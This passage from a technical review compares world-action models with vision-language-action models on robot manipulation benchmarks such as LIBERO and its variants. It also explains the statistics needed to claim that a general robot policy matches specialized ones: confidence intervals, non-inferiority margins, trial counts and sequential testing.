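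Their cleanest comparison is between Fast-WAM and StarVLA, neither of which had large-scale pretraining on robot or human manipulation data. On LIBERO, Fast-WAM scored 97.6% and StarVLA 96.6%. On LIBERO-Plus, which Zhou and colleagues used to test changed scenes, Fast-WAM scored 51.5% and StarVLA 74.1%. Wang and colleagues also built their own WAM, OpenWAM-α, and pretrained it on about 6,400 hours of human and robot recordings. It scored 99.3% on LIBERO but 69.2% on LIBERO-Plus, where the VLA π0.5 scored 84.4%. They suggest that predicting video gives a WAM more to learn from, which helps it fit the training data, but that in an unfamiliar scene errors would build up over the length of the predicted video.

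This does not strictly contradict the earlier experiments by Zhou and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues, which mainly compared WAMs with other WAMs. Access to the future could make a WAM more robust but still worse than a good VLA.

The proposed explanation does not fit Fast-WAM, though. Fast-WAM predicts no video at test time, so no errors can build up in it. It is also the very design that generalized poorly in both of the other studies, which makes it a weak representative of WAMs in a test of generalization. A wider selection of LIBERO-Plus scores gives a less clear picture:

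| System | Family | Pretrained on robot data | Changed camera | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA | VLA | No | 52.5% | 74.1% |
| π0.5 | VLA | Yes | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | No | 16.4% | 51.5% |
| Fast-WAM with access to the future | WAM | No | 36.4% | 67.7% |
| Simple-WAM | WAM | No | 55.6% | 79.5% |
| ImageWAM | WAM | No | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| OpenWAM-α | WAM | Yes | 33.8% | 69.2% |
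| ABot-M0.5 | WAM | Yes | 70.5% | 83.4% |

The scores for Simple-WAM and for Fast-WAM with access come from Zhou and colleagues, and the rest from OpenWAM. The two studies obtained similar overall scores for plain Fast-WAM, 53.8% and 51.5%, so comparing their results is reasonable. Among the systems without robot pretraining, StarVLA scores higher than Fast-WAM, with or without access, but lower than Simple-WAM and ImageWAM. Which family ranks higher therefore depends on which WAM is compared. ImageWAM predicts only one future frame, and Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that shorter predictions are more robust.

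Training data probably explains another part of the disagreement. OpenWAM-α's failures on LIBERO-Plus came mostly from moved cameras (33.8%) and image noise (39.8%), while it scored 97.0% under changed lighting. Wang and colleagues note that its pretraining included few recordings of single-armed robots, and that the real ones came from DROID, with fixed camera positions. ABot-M0.5 also predicts pixels over several frames, but it trained on far more varied single-arm data and did much better. They conclude that enough data can make up for the weaknesses of either family. This is plausible, but ABot-M0.5 differs from OpenWAM-α in other ways, and nobody in these studies trained one design on both collections.

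The choice of test also matters. In Kapoor and colleagues' DROID simulation, the version of π0.5 that its developers had fine-tuned on DROID succeeded in 65.0% of trials, while the WAM that generates the future succeeded in 96.7%. Moving a camera in a known scene and putting the robot in a new scene both depart from the training data, but a policy may handle one much better than the other. Wang and colleagues' own real-robot tests also fit poorly with their conclusion. With a robotic hand that was absent from its pretraining data, OpenWAM-α did better than π0.5 even after they changed the objects, layout, lighting or background, although some margins were small. In one such test, it collected all the shuttlecocks in 4 of 15 trials, and π0.5 did so in 3.

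The video generator probably didn't cause the conflict, because Fast-WAM, Simple-WAM, iWAM and OpenWAM-α all start from the same 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2. Sharing a starting model makes comparisons between them cleaner, but it also makes their agreement weak evidence about other video models. A WAM and a VLA are harder to compare fairly because, by definition, the WAM's main network is first trained on video and the VLA's on captioned images. Training both on the same robot recordings would not remove that difference.

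### Behaviour that success rates miss

In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) looked for differences in how robots succeed. They ran seven released policies on LIBERO, where six succeeded at least 95% of the time, and measured how far each policy displaced objects unrelated to the task. Cosmos Policy, a WAM that predicts future frames together with its commands, moved these objects about a twentieth as far as π0.5 did, while Fast-WAM moved them as far as π0.5 did.

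Mai and colleagues see this as support for predicting the future while the robot runs, but their other results support it less clearly. VLA-JEPA, which they class as a WAM, drops its predictions at test time and still disturbed very little. LingBot-VA generates the future and disturbed a good deal, though they could test it only on LIBERO's long tasks. The seven policies also differ in their networks and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of prediction.

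### Replacing robot data with human video

OpenWAM also includes experiments that change one factor at a time, one of which tests the use of video without robot action labels. Wang and colleagues pretrained several copies of a model on 600 hours of data each. One copy received only robot recordings. Others received 350 hours of first-person human video and 250 hours of robot recordings, either one after the other or mixed together. All the copies then learned RoboTwin's tasks from labelled demonstrations in plain scenes.

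The copy pretrained only on robot data did best in plain scenes. The copies also pretrained on human video did better in randomized scenes, which were new to every copy, and the order of the two kinds of data made little difference. Replacing more than half of the robot data with human video therefore improved generalization but slightly reduced performance in familiar conditions. The remaining 250 hours of robot recordings still supplied action labels during pretraining, as did the demonstrations afterwards, so the experiment supports using less labelled data but not eliminating it.

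## What matching specialized systems on five tasks can show

BAAI's claim that Orca matches specialized systems on five robotics tasks could mean that their success rates were similar, that a statistical test found no significant difference, or that the trials showed any real difference to be smaller than a margin set beforehand. The third claim is much stronger than the other two, because a small test can easily produce similar scores or a non-significant difference even when one system is much better. Showing that two systems are about equally good takes far more trials than most robot studies run.

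### Similar scores, no significant difference, and equivalence

Suppose a specialist puts a cup on a shelf in 18 of 20 trials (90%) and a general model does so in 17 (85%). Each score is an estimate of how often the policy would succeed in the long run. The uncertainty in that estimate can be expressed as a 95% interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives about 70–97% for the specialist and 64–95% for the general model. Combining the two gives an interval for the difference, which runs from the general model being 27 percentage points worse to its being 17 points better.

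A significance test can also miss a large gap between two policies. It estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the policies were equally good, and researchers usually call the gap significant if that figure is below 5%. *SHAPE* (2026), which teaches robots from first-person human recordings, uses Fisher's exact test to compare policies after 20 trials per task. If a specialist succeeded in 18 of those trials (90%) and a general model in only 12 (60%), the difference would not be significant, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6.5% of the time.

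To demonstrate equivalence, testers choose a margin in advance, such as 10 percentage points, and check that the whole interval for the difference lies inside it. A claim to match specialists needs only the one-sided version, called non-inferiority, which rules out that the new system is worse by more than the margin. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this test, with a margin of 5% of normal performance, when they measured how faults in a robot's set-up affect policies in simulation. With 168,000 episodes at each level of severity, they found that the mildest faults left success at 98.1% of its normal level, with an interval of 97.8–98.4%, so the loss was within the margin. Slightly larger faults left it at 90.7%, which failed the test. In the cup example, the interval stretches to 27 points worse, so the general model would fail with a margin of 10 points or even 25.

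### How many trials a comparison takes

According to *Physical AI*, it takes about 356 trials of each policy to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. This assumes a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equally good policies and an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap. With 20 trials of each, a test would detect that gap about one time in ten.

Showing that a general policy matches a specialized one also takes many trials. If both have a true success rate of 85%, about 200 trials of each give an 80% chance of showing that the general policy is at most 10 percentage points worse. A 5-point margin takes about 800 trials of each. Testing five tasks separately with 200 trials of each policy would take 2,000 trials, or about 67 hours on one robot at two minutes per trial.

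Pooling the tasks helps somewhat. If all five tasks had the same results as the cup task, the specialist would succeed in 90 of 100 trials and the general model in 85. The general model could then be anywhere from 14 points worse to 4 points better, an interval that still doesn't rule out a gap larger than the 10-point margin.

Tests on real robots are usually small, typically 10 to 60 trials according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026). *NoTVLA* (2025) used five real-robot tasks with 20 trials for each policy, and its developers describe the results as a sanity check, not primary evidence of broad generalization. Many papers leave out the number of trials. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and could find the number of trials behind a success rate in only 70.

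### The choice of specialist

Matching a specialized system is impressive only if that system is good, which depends heavily on how carefully it was tuned. The vision-language-action model OpenVLA scored 76.5% on the LIBERO benchmark with its developers' original fine-tuning and 95.3% with a better fine-tuning recipe. Adding a wrist camera and joint readings raised the score to 97.1%. A new model that scored 77% would match OpenVLA as first released but fall about 18 points short of the 95.3% that OpenVLA reached with better fine-tuning alone.

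The share of training data that comes from the test tasks matters as much. Jiang, Tan and colleagues showed this in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026), using SIMPLER, the simulated benchmark that mimic-video's developers also used. X-VLA, a general policy with 900 million parameters and broad pretraining, had succeeded in 92 of 96 trials there. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, with only 22 million parameters and no robot pretraining, on 120 scripted demonstrations recorded in the simulator close to the test conditions. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, though they had learned only those tasks in that simulator.

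The significance of a match between Orca and the specialized systems would depend on the demonstrations each learned from. If they all used the same ones, a match would suggest that the general base did not hurt performance. If Orca needed only a tenth as many, it would be evidence that the base reduces the need for action labels. If Orca had more, the extra data alone could explain the result.

Testers can also favour one side without meaning to. *SuperSuit* (2026) tested three saved versions of each policy on a real robot and reported the best one, which it acknowledges biases the scores upward. Doing this only for the new model would give it an advantage over the specialist. Comparing a new result with a published score is riskier still, because the two papers may define success differently. Abuelsamen found that 98 of the 113 papers stated a criterion, and no two were the same. One paper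 on grasping required the robot to hold an object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another required half a second in simulation. *Physical AI* adds that a 90% success rate with retries is not the same as 90% on the first attempt.

### Why five tasks sample few situations

More trials of the same five tasks make the scores more precise, but they reveal little about a sixth task. Trials of one task share the same objects and much the same movements, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Cui and colleagues found that their policies succeeded 76.7% of the time at medium severity. When they treated every episode as independent, the interval was 76.5–76.9%. When they treated each task as the independent unit, it was 74.2–78.9%, about twelve times as wide, even with 40 tasks.

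Counting wins across five tasks can't show that one system is better than another at the usual 5% threshold, even if it wins all five. If two systems were equally good and chance decided the winner of each task, one or the other would win all five in 2 of the 32 possible outcomes, or 6.25% of the time.

The calculation also treats the tasks as a random sample of what a robot might have to do, but developers choose their own tasks, often in one room with one robot and one camera position. *SHAPE* sensibly compares policies within each task before combining the comparisons, so differences in difficulty don't distort the result, but the conclusion still covers only those tasks. An average over five tasks can also hide near-total failure on one. For example, two world-action models with nearly equal averages opened a microwave in 62% and 3% of trials.

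### What LIBERO scores hide

Studies of the LIBERO benchmark show how much a high score can fail to measure, though BAAI's five tasks may be unrelated to it. LIBERO's four groups of ten tasks all use a simulated Franka arm. One task is to put two moka pots on a stove. Each task has 50 fixed starting arrangements, and the simulator checks whether the robot reached the goal. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported LIBERO results, according to Jiang and colleagues.

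The scores are now so high that they barely separate good systems. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six released systems for 6,000 episodes each, and all six scored between 96.5% and 98.1%. Jiang and colleagues examined the record scores that papers had claimed on LIBERO and could prove from the published averages that the improvement was significant in only 19.8% of cases. (Most of the other improvements may be real. The averages alone often cannot settle it.)

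Jiang and colleagues also tested a 90-million-parameter model with no large-scale robot pretraining and no language encoder. It received a learned code for each task instead of the instruction. On three of the four LIBERO task groups, it came within a percentage point of the best published result, and on the long tasks it scored 92.4%, against a record of 98.8%. A high LIBERO score is therefore weak evidence that a policy can interpret instructions or needed its pretraining.

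The training scenes partly explain high scores on LIBERO. Developers often train and test on nearly identical LIBERO environments, as Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboLab*. They built 120 new simulated tasks and tested only policies trained on real recordings. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded 28.0% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a version adapted to LIBERO succeeded 96.5% of the time on that benchmark. Some of the difference must come from the harder tasks and the switch from real images to simulated ones, so the 28.0% doesn't measure how well π0.5 works on a real robot.

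Three variants of LIBERO keep its basic tasks and change the conditions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes seven, including the camera angle, the lighting, the arm's starting position and the wording of the instruction. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved, and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different position. Rewording the instruction lowered success rates less on average, but this did not show that the models understood language well. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, it usually still picked up the original one.

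LIBERO-RIG changes the robot's set-up but keeps the task the same. Cui and colleagues tested eleven kinds of change, such as a remounted camera, a miscalibrated arm and worn gripper pads, each at five levels of severity. The average success rate of eight models fell from 93.2% in normal conditions to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. Extra training on altered images helped with moved scene cameras but not with faults that don't show in the images, such as an arm that moves in a slightly rotated direction.

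When Cui and colleagues changed how many times a second the robot received commands, the two policies that predict video together with their actions, Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA, did worst. Cui and colleagues suspect that learning from video at a fixed frame rate makes a policy depend on that timing. Two policies are weak evidence for this, but developers of any world model meant for robots could easily test it.

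In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language-action models with 22 disturbances, including blurred images, delayed commands and misleading additions to the instruction. Success rates fell from 79–97% in normal conditions to 40–63% when averaged across the disturbances. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction made two models fail almost every time, while the other five kept at least 60% of their normal success rate.

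Each of these studies includes systems that would count as matching on the standard tasks:

| Changes to the standard tasks | Systems compared | Standard tasks | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus: objects moved or added | One-camera OpenVLA-OFT and the latent-action UniVLA | 95.3% and 95.2% | 72.3% and 34.3% |
| LIBERO-RIG: average over 11 changes to the set-up | Cosmos Policy and X-VLA | 97.3% and 97.6% | 80.8% and 71.0% |
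| LIBERO-MOR: average over 22 disturbances | GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA | 95.0% and 95.0% | 57.4% and 49.7% |

Scores from different studies need to be compared with care, even when they come from the same benchmark. *OpenWAM* reports that Fast-WAM scored 16.4% on LIBERO-Plus with the camera moved, while Wang and colleagues measured 44.7%. Wang and colleagues warn that different checkpoints, prompts and stopping rules can all change a score, but nobody has established which of these explains the gap. UniVLA scored 95.2% on the standard tasks in Fei and colleagues' study and 79.0% in Chen and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues limited every model to 220 steps, which may have been too few for some of the long tasks.

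### The case for small tests on real robots

Real-robot trials take a lot of time and labor because somebody has to put the objects back, watch the robot and record the outcome, and one robot can run only one trial at a time. Researchers still use them as the standard for judging simulations. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) write in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that simulators get details such as friction, contact and lighting wrong, and that robot policies can be sensitive to these errors.

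Sensor errors are one example of what a simulation can miss. LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR both tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT with noise added to the arm's reported position. The noise made almost no difference to either policy in LIBERO-RIG, but every model in LIBERO-MOR lost about half of its success rate or more. The two benchmarks may have added the noise at different points. Cui and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time when only the policy received positions with 2 centimetres of noise, but 47% of the time when the noise affected the controller that moves the arm. A faulty joint sensor on a real robot would affect both the policy and the controller, so someone testing a real arm doesn't have to guess where the error enters.

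A person who watches each trial can also catch scoring mistakes. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), 5 of 200 simulated scenes counted as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that stood still would have scored 2.5%. The developers removed those scenes and checked a recording of every remaining success.

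Twenty trials can expose a serious weakness in a policy, but they can't show that two good policies perform equally well. If a policy fails all 20, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends only to about 17%. Small tests can also separate policies that differ greatly, especially when both start from the same scenes. In one *SuperSuit* comparison, two ways of encoding the arm's commands led to 8 and 1 successes in 20 matched trials. The difference was statistically significant, as it was with two other saved versions of the policies.

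Testers can get more out of each trial by recording partial progress. A policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both score 0% if only complete success counts. Snyder and colleagues combine partial credit with *sequential testing*, which lets testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They run the policies in pairs of trials and keep a running total that starts at 1. After each pair, they update it:

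$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\bigr).$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the results of the new and old policies, each between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If $\xi$ stayed at 0.5, each clear win for the new policy would multiply the total by 1.5 and each clear loss would halve it. Testers can stop and declare the new policy better when the total reaches 20, because a policy that is no better on average has at most a 5% chance of ever getting there. At $\xi = 0.5$, eight clear wins in a row would be enough.

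On data that included more than 4,500 real-robot trials, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test. But it tests whether one policy is better than the other, so running out of trials before the total reaches 20 does not show that the two match. To test for non-inferiority, one could add the chosen margin to $r_1 - r_0$ in the formula, so that the total still grows when the new policy is worse by less than the margin.

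Badithela and colleagues save trials by combining a few real ones with many simulated ones. They run a policy in a large number of simulated scenes, repeat some of those scenes on a real robot, and use the repeated scenes to correct the simulation's average:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average simulated score} + \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated) in the repeated scenes}.$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. Testers repeat 30 of those scenes on the real robot, where the policy succeeds 21 times, compared with 27 in simulation. Simulation overestimates success on those scenes by 20 points, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 60%. The real trials alone would give 70%, but the policy's 90% success rate on the same 30 scenes in simulation suggests they were easier than average. In Badithela and colleagues' experiments, the method achieved similar certainty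 with 20–25% fewer real trials. It helps only if simulated results predict real ones reasonably well, and Badithela and colleagues include a case where they did not.

Other groups have reduced the human work that real trials require. AutoEval, which *Physical AI* describes, uses one learned model to judge success and another to reset the scene. One robot ran about 850 episodes a day of drawer opening and similar tasks, with three human interventions. At that rate, 2,000 trials would take less than three days. AutoEval's results had a correlation of 0.94 with those of human-run tests. The approach suits tasks that a robot can reset by itself, and errors by the automatic judge could still bias the success rates.
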